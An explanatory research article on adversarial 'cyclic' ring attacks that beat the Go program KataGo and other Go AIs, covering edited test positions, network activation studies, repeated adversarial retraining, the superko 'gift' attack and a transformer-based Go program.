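KataGo's network probably evaluates rings with one stone missing much like complete ones, which raises a further question about the literal version. A count that passed only between touching stones would stop at the gap and come out right. But good players treat two stones as connected if the opponent cannot separate them, and a network that judges life and death well has to do the same. It would then pass counts across a gap that the ring's owner can always close, so a nearly complete ring would behave like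 a complete one. On this reading, the stones that have to form a loop are those the network treats as connected, which may differ from the group as the rules define it.

Wu was more than 70% confident that the main cause is a combination of convolutional networks and too few rings in the training data, even if the details are wrong or other effects play a part. This claim is broader than the explanation that KataGo counts liberties more than once. The estimate would still apply if KataGo miscounted eyes instead of liberties, or made some messier error while passing information around the loop.

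Wu also asked whether a transformer, a type of network that does not rely on passing information between neighbouring points, would have the same problem, but thought it could go either way. Tseng and colleagues later found that a Go program built on a transformer also loses to ring attacks. This is evidence against convolutions being a necessary cause, but not against the shortage of rings being a cause.

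When Wu proposed the explanation, nobody had traced how a Go network counts liberties. In the same discussion, Haoxing Du, who had studied the internals of Leela Zero's policy network, said that one group of researchers had looked at a problem related to liberty counting but "didn't get very far". Du had not examined the cyclic attack, but thought it would probably not be hard to get a rough idea of why it works.

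## Evidence from edited positions and from inside the network

If a closed loop is what misleads KataGo, opening the loop should correct the evaluation, even when doing so makes no difference to the game. Wu tested this by editing positions, as did Wang and colleagues, who also looked inside the network for the effect of the loop.

### Opening the ring by one stone

A ring with a cut at one point is still a single connected group, because its stones remain joined the long way round. An edit can therefore open the loop and leave nearly everything else as it was. The two versions form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in only one small respect. Wang and colleagues made three such pairs and a control:

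| Source of the position | Edit | KataGo's group | Effect on the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Two adjacent stones swap colours | Dead | Opens it |
| Game between a member of the team and KataGo | One stone changes colour | Dead | Opens it |
| Based on a game between the adversary and KataGo | One stone moves by one point | Alive | Opens it, but KataGo could still close it |
| Control, derived from the same adversary game | A different latest move | Same in both versions | None, because the loop is already broken |

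In the first three pairs, the groups keep the same liberties and the same life-or-death status, and the best next moves stay the same. The score changes only in the pair from the human game, by at most one point, which is too little to change who is winning. The hand-built position is deliberately simple and offers few moves, so it contains little else for the network to misjudge.

Wang and colleagues gave the positions directly to the network, without search. Many KataGo checkpoints evaluated the two versions of each dead ring very differently. The paper calls the differences dramatic but gives no win probabilities, so their exact size is unclear. But the group is dead in both versions, so at least one evaluation must be badly wrong.

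The edit also barely changes the network's input. In the design Wu published in 2019, the network receives a full-sized board as 18 yes-or-no maps, or 6,498 values. Changing the colour of one stone directly changes two of those values, one in the map of each player's stones. The liberty maps should stay almost the same, because the edit barely changes the liberties.

This counts against several simpler explanations. If KataGo rated all large groups as alive, or became less accurate when far ahead, it should evaluate both versions alike, since the size of the group and the score barely change. The oddness of the position can't explain the difference either, because both versions are about equally odd.

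The result also qualifies a remark by Tseng and colleagues that Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes. KataGo's network responds strongly when a loop closes, but its evaluation is wrong. This response doesn't require a special ring detector, because a count that travelled around the loop more than once would also change when the loop opened.

Opening the loop also removed the misjudgement in Wu's edited positions, from the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. These positions were more numerous but less formal. Wu opened the loop with a crosscut, a 2×2 square in which each player holds two opposite corners. The crosscut separates the ring's stones at that point but keeps the inside group enclosed, so the result shows that KataGo doesn't misjudge every position in which one group surrounds another.

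Wu didn't say how many positions these tests included, and Wang and colleagues published only two pairs with dead rings. But the two sets of tests agree, and together they are good evidence that the closed loop triggers the error, though they can't show what the network does with the loop.

### The same positions in other programs

The errors Wu found in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo also came directly from the policy and value heads, so they didn't depend on whether an attacker could get each program to build a ring.

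Leela Zero is the most informative of the three because it receives no liberty counts. Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023) reports that Leela Zero's network receives only the stones on the board at the last eight time steps and which player is to move. KataGo's liberty maps therefore can't be the source of the error, and they evidently don't prevent it.

The evidence about two Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, is weaker. In the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers said that a Bilibili video shows both programs misjudging ring positions that KataGo also misjudges. The team had not confirmed this at the time.

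An experienced Go player commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* explains that differences in style could still lower the adversary's win rate against these programs. While the adversary prepares the capture, a different program may choose another of several almost equally good moves and spoil the attack without detecting any danger. KataGo gives weight to the score, and Wu writes in a comment on Du's study that programs which try hard to maximise their score are probably easier to exploit because they ignore the opponent's moves more often.

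### Forecasts during lost games

Edited positions show the error at a single moment, while KataGo's forecasts during its losses show how the error develops over a game. As in the annotated games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays high and often drops sharply just before the capture.

To measure this over many games, Wang and colleagues used cross-entropy loss, a standard penalty for wrong forecasts:

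$$L=-\ln p$$

Here *p* is the probability that KataGo gave to the actual result. If KataGo gives itself a 99% chance of winning, the loss is 0.01 if it wins and 4.6 if it loses, since *p* is then only 0.01. A 50% forecast gives a loss of 0.69 in either case.

Wang and colleagues calculated this for Latest with 4,096 visits and used its self-play games as a baseline. In games that the adversary won, the loss was above the baseline for most of the game and came close to it only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. That can be well after the decisive mistake, since the players often continue for a long time after it.

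A large prediction loss early in the game doesn't prove that KataGo is misjudging a ring. In the annotated game described earlier, KataGo was winning until move 189, and a competent player could have kept the lead. Its forecast was wrong about the result because KataGo later blundered. The value head also learned to predict the results of self-play, where the opponent would probably not have attacked the ring, so a forecast of 99% at move 100 may be accurate for the kind of game it trained on.

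KataGo's forecasts are clearly wrong only after its last chance to save the group, when the position is lost but KataGo often still gives itself a 99% chance of winning. In the sampled games against the final adversary, this stage lasted about eight moves on average. Even then, the forecasts combine the network's output with the results of search, so a sudden drop may mean only that the search has reached the capture. Tests with edited positions avoid both problems by comparing the network's raw output on two boards that should get the same evaluation.

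The adversary's steadier forecasts may come partly from learning how KataGo behaves, rather than from skill at judging rings. Its value head was trained on games against KataGo, so it can predict a win from a bad position because KataGo usually goes on to lose. The player who commented on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* noticed that the adversary often reaches a winning position and then plays several moves that would throw it away against an alert opponent. KataGo rarely takes advantage, so the adversary never learns that these moves are mistakes.

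### Nine checkpoints compared

Wang and colleagues examined activations to find where in the network the error arises. An activation is the value of one channel at one point on the board after a given layer. Latest has 92,416 activations per layer on a full-sized board. They count the input layer as layer 1 and the network's 40 blocks, each of which normally contains two convolutions, as layers 2 to 41.

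They compared Latest with four earlier and four later checkpoints, spaced at roughly equal intervals of training. Only the last two, numbered 559 and 580, had trained on added ring positions. The first and last of the nine checkpoints are each about 1.02 billion training steps from Latest, so they should differ from it by similar amounts if ordinary training explained the changes.

The comparison used the intact ring from the human game and went through several steps:

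1. Wang and colleagues found the largest activation in each layer of each checkpoint. It grew from the early layers to the late ones, and the two retrained checkpoints followed a somewhat different curve from the others.
2. They subtracted Latest's activations from those of each other checkpoint and took the largest difference in each layer. The retrained checkpoints differed from Latest much more than the others did.
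3. Later layers have larger activations anyway, so they divided each difference by Latest's largest activation in the same layer. Up to about layer 11, the checkpoints differed little. After that, checkpoint 580 gradually moved away from the rest, noticeably from about layer 16 and strongly from layers 21 and 22.
4. One unusual activation can determine a maximum, so they repeated the comparison with the average of each channel. The checkpoints followed similar curves up to layer 21, where both retrained ones separated from the others.

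Wang and colleagues infer that KataGo's misjudgement takes place in the later layers, perhaps especially around layer 21. But the layers that change during retraining need not be the ones that caused the error. If early layers overcount a ring's liberties, for example, retraining could teach later layers to ignore that count when other signs indicate a ring. The early layers would then hardly change, even though the error began there.

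The comparison also uses only one position. It shows that the retrained networks process this ring differently from Latest, but not whether they differ just as much on ordinary positions. The earlier checkpoints control for the amount of training. Testing a set of ordinary positions as well would have controlled for general changes in the network.

### Two channels at layer 26

Wang and colleagues then plotted all 256 channels instead of summarising each layer with one number. At layer 26, two or three channels differed between Latest and checkpoint 580 across the whole board, most clearly those labelled M4 and K15 (these labels refer to channels, not board points). Some early layers also had channels that differed across the whole board, but only slightly.

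Next, Wang and colleagues kept the network the same and changed the position. When they opened the ring from the human game, the same channels changed in Latest. Layer 25 showed little difference, but layer 26 showed a strong one concentrated in a few channels. The hand-built pair gave the same result with the signs reversed. They attribute the reversal to a different player being due to move.

Retraining the network and opening the ring affected the same channels, even though the first changes the network's weights and the second changes only the board. M4 and K15 showed no unusual change in the control, where neither version contains a closed ring, so they don't simply react to any small edit.

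The pair with the living ring produced a fainter difference in both channels. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the group is safe even without the false impression created by the loop. But this pair also differs from the first two in that KataGo can still close the gap, whereas in those an enemy stone blocks it. If the network treats a ring with one stone missing much like a complete one, as the adversary's games suggest, that would also make the difference smaller. Testing a living ring with an enemy stone in the gap would show which explanation is right.

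M4 and K15 might carry the network's estimate of who is winning rather than represent rings. That estimate changes when the network stops treating a dead group as safe. This reading is consistent with the channels changing across the whole board, not only at the ring, and with their signs depending on who is to move. Du found that Leela Zero also spreads this kind of information across the board. Its value head reads positive and negative evidence about the result from two offset checkerboard patterns.

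Retraining would affect such channels too, since the retrained network evaluates the position differently. The control doesn't test this possibility, because its edit leaves the game unchanged and so shouldn't change the network's estimate. A stronger control would use a position that has no ring but where one stone decides who wins. The living ring is some evidence against this reading, since the channels differ even though KataGo is winning in both versions, but the network could still estimate a higher chance of winning in one version than in the other.

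Whatever the channels represent, the cause probably lies earlier in the network. Wang and colleagues note that the retrained checkpoints begin to differ before layer 26, so M4 and K15 may not be the root of the problem. The network's layout also suggests an earlier cause. By about layer 9, there have been enough convolutions for a change at one edge of the board to affect the opposite edge. By layer 26, information has had about 50 steps to travel, enough to go all the way around many rings.

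Wang and colleagues didn't locate a liberty counter, but their method could easily have missed one. If the network counts liberties by passing numbers along the stones, the extra counts should appear mainly on the ring. A ring of 40 stones covers only 11% of the board, so averaging over the whole channel would dilute the signal, and a search for channels that change everywhere would miss it. The lack of an obvious difference before layer 26 is therefore not good evidence against repeated counting. A more direct test would track the activations on the ring's stones from layer to layer and check whether they rise with each lap in the closed version but not in the open one.

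### Testing a channel by changing it

So far, the evidence shows only that the two channels correlate with the error. To test whether they affect KataGo's judgement, someone would have to change their activations and leave the rest of the network alone. Du used this technique, called activation patching, to study how Leela Zero reads ladders.

In a ladder, the defender escapes if one of the defender's stones, called a ladder breaker, lies in the path of the chase. Du made 50 pairs of boards, each with one version that had a breaker and one that didn't. Without a breaker, the policy head typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7%. With a breaker, it gave 3.4%. Du then ran the network on the board without a breaker but replaced selected activations with those from the other board. The effect of a replacement is

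$$\frac{\ell_{\text{patched}}-\ell_{\text{clear}}}{\ell_{\text{breaker}}-\ell_{\text{clear}}}$$

where *ℓ* is the logarithm of the move's probability. The subscript *clear* refers to the board without a breaker. A result of 0% means that the replaced activations made no difference, and 100% means that they account for the whole change.

Du replaced the activations of channel 118 in the first five blocks, only 1,805 numbers, and measured an effect of 79.9%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. Replacing channel 118 reduces the typical probability of the ladder move from about 40% to about 6%, although the board hasn't changed.

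The same test would suit the ring pairs. A researcher could run Latest on the closed ring, replace M4 and K15 with their activations from the open version, and check whether the value head's output then reflected that the group was dead. If so, the channels would help carry the error to the output; otherwise, they would probably be a side effect. Wang and colleagues suggest targeting interventions at these channels but don't report any.

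Even a successful test would not establish what the channels represent. Channel 118 looks like a ladder detector in Du's pairs, but it barely changed when Du moved a stone so that there was no ladder. Du also could not fully explain how the channel forms, since a set of 154 combinations of layer and channel recovered only about 40% of its effect. A ring is probably harder to trace than a simple ladder because its status depends on stones all around the loop and on the groups inside and outside it.

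Research on KataGo itself suggests a similar difficulty. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) breaks down the output of KataGo's value network into the effects of combinations of stones. Relatively few combinations mattered, but most of those involved many stones. This is consistent with the effect of a ring depending on all its parts together, but it doesn't show how the network combines them.

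### What a liberty counter might look like

Two researchers working alongside Du began studying how Leela Zero recognises that a group in atari can escape, which requires it to identify the whole group and its liberties. Du thought an answer might explain the cyclic attack. A member of Wang's team said in the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that they also planned to study the network's internal mechanism, but the team's next paper, by Tseng and colleagues, focused on new defences and a different architecture.

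Wu doubts that the network contains a neat counting mechanism. In the comment on Du's study, Wu points to older positions in which Leela Zero couldn't tell that a large group was in atari, or soon would be. Wu takes them as a sign that such networks learn many overlapping rules of thumb that nearly always work but fail in cases too rare for training to correct. If so, double counting around a loop might be one of several faults in how the network handles large groups.

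Instead of literal liberties, the network may also count the moves needed for a capture, which Wu calls "fighting liberties". A group might have four fighting liberties against one neighbour and six against another, and a ko can make the count uncertain. A researcher who searched only for channels that match the literal number of liberties could therefore miss the count the network uses.

Wu recommends studying eyes first. Wu's tests of the programs' outputs suggested that they misjudge eyes on a ring in the same way they misjudge liberties. An overcount of eyes should also be easier to trace, since it makes a group look alive whatever surrounds it. But a group with no eyes, surrounded only by living groups, is dead however many liberties it has, so a network could greatly overcount its liberties and still judge the group correctly.

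## What retraining and a different architecture reveal about the cause

If KataGo misjudges rings because its training contained too few of them, adding more should fix the problem. If the cause is its convolutions, a network without them should judge rings correctly. Wu tried adding rings to the training, and Tseng and colleagues tried both changes, but trained attackers still beat every program they defended this way.

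### Ring positions in KataGo's training

Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu called this a "very early experiment" to test whether a tiny share of such positions would make the network learn them. According to Tseng and colleagues, 0.08% of self-play games began from positions Wu wrote by hand, based on the original adversary's strategy. KataGo then played both sides, so the value head learned from games in which the ring could be captured. The share rose to a few tenths of a per cent as Go players online found other kinds of ring.

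The added positions protected KataGo from the adversary that inspired them, but only after several hundred million training steps. By May 2023, KataGo's network beat that adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games without any search, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack team's website. Latest had lost every game it played against the adversary without search. The December 2023 network never lost to it.

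Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against the May 2023 network, and its win rate recovered. The adversary still captured rings, but it built them at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. Tseng and colleagues trained this new adversary further against two later networks.

| KataGo network | Extra training for the adversary (GPU-days) | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with more search |
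|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The 17.5% comes from only 40 games. The extra training was cheap compared with the networks' own. The May 2024 network had taken an estimated 41,511 GPU-days, so 293 is less than 1% of its total. Even if the count includes everything the adversary inherited from earlier runs, the share is only 9%. (The same estimates put Latest at 21,681 GPU-days, well above Wang and colleagues' lower bound, which would reduce the original adversary's share from 14% to about 10%.)

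The adversary trained against the December 2023 network builds nearly the same inside group in every game, a shape in which the two sides cut each other at two points. Tseng and colleagues suspect that retraining had stopped attacks using many other kinds of ring, leaving only a narrow range that still worked. In February 2024, Wu added positions from this adversary's games to KataGo's training. The same adversary won 3% of its games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits.

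The next adversary got around this by building larger, oblong rings. It had trained against KataGo using at most 1,024 visits and was still improving when the run ended. It won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained to beat that network. KataGo was therefore already weak against large rings before the February additions, which did not remove the weakness.

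The retrained networks seem to have learned about particular kinds of ring. If they had learned to go around a loop once and then stop counting, a bigger loop should not fool them. In the toy liberty count, the overcount shrinks as the ring gets longer. But one conjecture is that retraining taught KataGo exceptions for rings of familiar sizes, as self-play had apparently done for the tiny loops around single eyes, so the old error could remain in larger rings. An adversary would also have a reason to build a large ring simply because capturing it wins more points.

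Retraining still helped. The original adversary won 72% of its games against Latest at ten million visits, while the best adversary against the May 2024 network won 56% at 65,536 visits. But extra search remained an inefficient defence. Tseng and colleagues found that each network needed more additional search to overcome the strongest adversaries than to overcome a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits. An amateur who took over at the right moment could save the game by capturing the inside group, which has few liberties and no way to escape.

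### The gift attack

One adversary trained against the December 2023 network learned to make KataGo give away two stones for no reason, an attack that doesn't involve rings. Tseng and colleagues started it from an early checkpoint of the original training run, before that run had settled on rings, hoping it would explore more widely. It won 91% of its games against KataGo with 512 visits.

The trick depends on a rule called positional superko, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo adds a second stone beside one that the adversary could already capture, and the adversary captures both by playing a single stone. KataGo cannot recapture that stone, because doing so would restore the position from before it added its second stone. The adversary then uses its next turn to make a second eye, which saves a group that should have been dead.

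In a game described in *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo revives one of the adversary's groups this way at move 344. It still appears to be winning, but at move 366 it makes the same mistake on the left side and loses.

A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about this research, suspected that the disaster was too many moves ahead for KataGo to notice. Wu replied that it was only two or three moves away and that neither of the network's heads detected it. Wu had changed the superko rule in these positions, and the network's predictions stayed the same. The shape is fairly common in real games, where the moves usually come in a different order and the extra stone does no harm. Wu's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from those harmless cases. KataGo's input marks moves that superko forbids, but the recapture becomes illegal only after the adversary has taken the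 two stones, so the mark appears too late to help KataGo avoid giving them away.

A shortage of training examples can explain KataGo's error in the gift attack, but double counting cannot, since there is no loop to count around. In both attacks, KataGo relies on a rule of thumb that almost always works in self-play, and an adversary steers the game to an exception. The gift attack therefore supports the broader part of Wu's explanation, that errors go uncorrected in rare positions, but not the part about double counting.

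The gift attack is also much easier to stop. Search finds a disaster two or three moves away far sooner than one eight moves away, and the attack weakens quickly as KataGo gets more visits. Pelrine could reproduce it by hand only when KataGo did not search; attempts against 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the gift. After Wu added gift positions to the training, the adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. But that result covers only the existing adversary, and a fixed ring attack had also been easy to stop.

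### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers added new ring positions only after someone had found them. Tseng and colleagues tried to speed this up by training a victim and an adversary in turn, starting with Latest and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained the victim against the newest adversary, whose weights stayed fixed, and then trained the adversary against the improved victim.

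The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary. It played the rest against itself to preserve its ordinary strength. It learned from both players' moves in self-play but only from its own moves against the adversary, so those games supplied about 10% of its training data on moves, a far larger share than in KataGo's official training.

In each round, the victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the newest adversary when it used 256 visits, though it seldom reached 100%, even against opponents that play Go very badly. With at least 16 visits, it could usually beat all the earlier adversaries too, probably because its training data still included games against them. Over nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

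The ninth adversary, which no victim had trained against, won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It took 1,005 GPU-days to train beyond the previous round, and it never faced an opponent using more than 512 visits in training. The final victim was still clearly superhuman at ordinary Go but had become slightly weaker. Latest beat it in 66% of games when both had 4,096 visits.

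All nine adversaries captured rings. What changed most was the group inside:

| Round | The adversary's inside group |
|---|---|
| 1 | Small and alive, inside a ring that KataGo is coaxed into giving an eye |
| 2 | Very large |
| 4–6 | Small, on the edge of the adversary's own territory, until KataGo enters and cuts it off |
| 7–8 | Contains between one and three kos |
| 9 | A diamond of four stones, which KataGo surrounds with a square |

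KataGo usually claims an area around a group that is already there, but in rounds 4 to 6 the adversary reversed this order. In round 9 it first settled on an inside group with two kos, then switched to the diamond. The rings also changed in size and location. Tseng and colleagues think that a human who knows how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all.

This fits poorly with the simplest version of the counting explanation. If the network overcounts around the loop, it should do so whatever lies inside, and a victim that had corrected the count should have become resistant to every variant at once. The victims evidently had not corrected it. They may have kept the faulty count and learned to override it in familiar attacks, which would fit the finding that retraining mostly changed the later layers of KataGo's network. Or there may never have been a single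 count to correct, only many separate misjudgements about rings. The results of the nine rounds are compatible with both explanations.

To check whether the final victim had become resistant to only one line of adversaries, Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries without using any of the intermediate victims. One started from the same early checkpoint as the gift adversary. After 1,401 GPU-days in total, about 5% of the compute used to train the victim, it won 81% of its games at 512 visits. It won 13% when it did no search itself, so its success was not due only to looking further ahead than the victim.

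This adversary finishes the attack in a new way. It leads the victim to build a ring containing bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones with a one-line gap between them. A joint is normally a secure connection because the owner can answer a move at one of the two points in the gap by playing at the other. The adversary also leaves many of its own stones in atari around the ring. At the end it threatens to split a joint, the victim connects, and that move fills the ring's last spare liberty. In the game described in *Iterated adversarial training*, the victim makes this mistake at move 222, and the adversary captures the whole ring at move 223. The victim could have saved the ring by capturing any of the stones in atari.

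The original adversary used much the same method against large groups early in its training, before it switched to rings. As in those cases, overcounting liberties does not fully explain the mistake, and deeper search usually prevents it. The adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits.

The other new adversary started from the finished cyclic adversary. It passes for its first few moves, for no clear reason, and then builds rings with an inside group much like the original's. It won 91% of its games at 512 visits but 5% at 4,096.

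Despite those two results, the final victim was still vulnerable with a lot of search, as the ninth adversary won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A failed attack is weak evidence of a sound defence, because training adversaries is unpredictable. The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against their own victims, which made those victims look robust until the ninth adversary beat all three. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the weaker adversaries had probably become stuck refining the first attack that partly worked.

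### A Go program without convolutions

Every Go program then known to misjudge rings used convolutions, or probably did in the case of closed commercial programs. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional layers. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention, which lets each patch take in information directly from any other. Here the image was the board, padded to 20×20 and divided into 100 patches of 2×2 points. Information can cross the board in one attention layer instead of many convolutional layers.

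The transformer program kept KataGo's inputs and output heads. Its strongest version had 16 layers and trained for 563 GPU-days. It trained only on games that transformers had played against themselves, so it could not have learned the error by imitating a convolutional program. Its training also included none of the hand-made positions that KataGo's developers use to correct known weaknesses.

The vision transformer trained more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker with the same amount of computing, but it still became very strong. Its estimated rating was 3863 at 32,768 visits and 3974 at 65,536, compared with 3877 for the highest rating any human had reached. A version on the KGS server played 1,000 ranked games and reached ninth place in the rankings at its peak.

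The transformer also won two of three games against professionals, according to *Vision transformer*, another page on the team's website. It beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan, and split two games with Ryan Li, a 4-dan. It lost to Li after misplaying the Flying Dagger, the complicated opening that KataGo had needed special training to handle. Li agreed to avoid that opening in the rematch. The transformer thus shared another weakness with older programs, again in positions that require knowledge it had not gained from self-play.

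The original cyclic adversary, with no further training, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. That rate is low, but this adversary loses to novices, and its results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo were similar. After another 409 GPU-days of training against the transformer, it won 78% of its games at 65,536 visits. The boards in its games tend to be crowded, with small inside groups and little open space. In one game, the transformer captures the inside group at move 255, but the adversary builds a new one in the same space and captures the ring at move 335. Pelrine also won by hand against the transformer at 65,536 visits.

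Tseng and colleagues also trained a 10-block convolutional network with the same settings, as a control. The adversary trained against the transformer often beat this network too, despite never having trained against it, so the attack was not specific to transformers. In both networks, the vulnerability appeared early in training and showed no sign of going away. Both also became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they became stronger. One would expect the opposite if the cause were simply a lack of skill, but the trend fits Pelrine's observation that weak networks sometimes save a ring by making unnecessary defensive moves.

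The control became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, which Tseng and colleagues take as a sign that transformers may be slightly more robust. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports a larger difference with a network that combines convolutions and transformer layers. In 24 games with ring patterns from Wang and colleagues' work, this network reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. It also raised accuracy at recognising ladders from 59.15% to 80.01%, so the improvement was not limited to rings.

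Architecture may therefore affect how often a network misjudges rings. But those 24 games came from an adversary trained against KataGo, and KataGo's retrained networks had also done well against familiar attacks. A fairer test would train a new adversary against the mixed network.

### What this does to the counting explanation

The transformer result shows that a network can have the weakness without convolutions. Wu had proposed that the weakness came from convolutions combined with too few rings in the training data, but the convolutions now look unnecessary. The result does not settle whether the network counts anything twice.

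A transformer can still overcount if it builds up its totals in stages. In the toy ring described earlier, *A<sub>i</sub>(t)* is the number of liberties on the *t* stones before stone *i*. A convolution extends this sum by one stone per layer. An attention layer could instead look up the total held by the stone *t* places back and add it to its own:

$$A_i(2t)=A_i(t)+A_{i-t}(t)$$

Each layer then doubles the distance covered, so five layers extend it from one stone to 32. In the same ring of 24 stones, the count from each side comes to eight, for a total of 16, but the ring has six. This only illustrates what a transformer could do, and nobody has shown that one does it.

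Attention could also avoid the error, because a layer that identified all the patches in a group could collect information from each of them exactly once, whatever the group's shape. But the network would first have to determine which stones belong together, which requires following the connections around the board. Rings are so rare in self-play that a method that fails on them barely hurts the network's performance there.

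The experiment refutes the claim that double counting depends on one architecture, but it does not rule out double counting as the cause. It does make that explanation somewhat less compelling, because part of its appeal was that convolutions naturally learn to pass counts from neighbour to neighbour. A transformer has more ways to count, and its losses to ring attacks do not show which one it uses. Since both designs fail in the same way, their shared training is a more likely cause than either design.

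The transformer's 16 layers may be too few to judge a ring, in which case its failure would be weak evidence about transformers in general. Tseng and colleagues answer that a network limited by depth should do better on small boards, where there is less to keep track of. But the transformer still lost to ring attacks on 13×13 boards and, at 512 visits, misjudged a hand-made ring on an 11×11 board, so a slightly deeper network is unlikely to help. The researchers do not rule out that a much deeper network would help, or that some other architecture would solve the problem.

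### Self-play and the variety of rings

With convolutions ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely cause. Training only against an opponent with the same strength and way of judging positions gives a program little incentive to explore. Both sides can settle on a way of assessing groups that works between them but fails badly on rings. The researchers recommend trying methods that train against a population of different strategies, as DeepMind did for the video game StarCraft II, or methods designed to approach play that no opponent can exploit, which produced a strong program for the board game Stratego.

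These tests leave open the more general possibility that the weakness comes from deep learning itself. All the programs tested used both deep networks and self-play, so the results cannot separate the effects of the two. Testing a network trained only on human games would not help much, because cyclic groups are rare in those games as well.

Wu puts more weight on the number of different situations a ring can create. In the comments on *Beyond the Board*, Wu advised against reading much into which ring an adversary ends up building. A ring may have a large eye, a small one or none. The group inside may be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring's connections may be solid or loose, and it may or may not be racing against a group outside. Those four features alone give 36 combinations. If the ring and the inside group can each have between one and ten liberties, there are 3,600 combinations, before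 allowing for kos, shared liberties or the size of the loop.

Ordinary capturing races are as varied as those involving rings, but self-play produces them all the time. Wu thinks that too little of what the network learns from them carries over to rings, so it has to learn about rings almost from scratch, from few examples, and ends up with many separate flaws. An adversary finds one or two of these flaws more or less by chance, keeps exploiting them, and has no reason to look for the others.

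This fits the history of the defences well. Training on each new set of positions stopped the attack they came from, but each new adversary found a different kind of ring, usually with a small fraction of the victim's compute. It also explains why the final victim of the nine rounds still lost after training against nine adversaries, because nine is a small sample of so many possibilities and most of those adversaries had descended from one another.

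The two accounts are compatible, since the first explains why rings are scarce in self-play and Wu's explains why adding a few is not enough. But they have different implications for training. If the main problem is too little variety among opponents, a better training scheme might discover rings without human help. If networks need examples of nearly every combination, even a varied population would have to produce an enormous number of ring fights. The nine rounds were a crude version of the first remedy, but finding each new attack took so many resources that the results are weak evidence of what a larger population could do.

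Wu's more recent comments rely less on double counting. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, published by March 2026, Wu said that nobody is entirely sure why networks make this mistake by default. Wu gave the example of the local test for real eyes, which fails on two-headed dragons and would make a network underestimate a ring's strength instead of overestimating it. More generally, Wu said that the network extrapolates from ordinary groups, which could lead to either error.

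### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

Wu also told Go Magic that, because of the added examples, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. But Wu called the underlying problem "still unsolved" and expected that a large enough loop, in the right combination with other factors, would still make the network fail. Work on KataGo's blind spots continued through 2025, according to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page. According to the same page, very shallow networks may be especially weak in positions with very large groups or capturing races, "more than neural nets in Go already are".

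KataGo has since started using transformers. According to its training notes, version 1.17.0, released on 29 July 2026, was the first to officially support them, and the notes described them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier KataGo networks. The developers uploaded the first transformers to the main training run on 25 August and began switching self-play to them. In September, they reported training issues that were probably making the transformers weaker than they should be. By November, a transformer was the strongest network with a reliable rating.

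None of these notes mentions cyclic attacks, and nobody appears to have published a test of one against KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks. The May 2024 network is the most recent with a measured win rate. The results for Tseng and colleagues' transformer do not carry over directly, because it was much weaker and had never trained on added ring positions, but they are a reason not to assume that KataGo's change of architecture solved the problem. A test would require training a new adversary against a current network, since every retrained KataGo network so far had already learned to beat the old adversaries.

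## Systematic error or random noise

No Go program's estimates are exactly right. Random noise makes some too high and others too low, so averaging many estimates reduces it. Averaging does not remove a systematic error, which has a predictable trigger and direction. An opponent can plan a game around such an error instead of waiting for a random one.

Suppose a program makes *n* estimates of the same quantity, such as the final score. Each has the same average error *b*, called the bias, plus a random part with variance *σ²*. If the random parts are independent, the mean squared error of the average is

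$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

More estimates reduce only the second term. If any two of the random parts have correlation *ρ*, the formula becomes

$$b^2+\rho\,\sigma^2+\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{n}$$

The middle term does not shrink either, because it comes from mistakes that the estimates share.

If a program's single score estimates have a root-mean-square error of 50 points, and that error is all independent noise, averaging eight estimates cuts it to about 18 points. If the noise has a correlation of 0.5 between estimates, averaging eight cuts the error to about 37 points, and averaging more cannot bring it below 35. If the 50 points consist of a bias of 48 and noise of 14, averaging eight estimates still leaves an error of about 48.

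### What KataGo's averaging can remove

KataGo can average over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, which would reduce the noise by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, if the eight errors were independent. But rotating or reflecting the board leaves the ring intact, so an error that the ring triggers should appear in all eight versions.

Latest lost every game to the cyclic adversary when it played without search. In that mode, KataGo by default averages its evaluations over different orientations of the board. However, the number of orientations is adjustable, and the evaluation settings that Tseng and colleagues list use only one, so this is not a clean test of whether the error is random noise. Comparing the evaluations of one ring in all eight orientations would show directly how much they vary.

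Search values a move by averaging the network's evaluations of the positions explored beneath it. Nearly all of those positions contain the same cyclic group, so their errors are strongly correlated and averaging cancels little of them. But search can also reach the capture of the group, which adds information that the earlier evaluations lacked.

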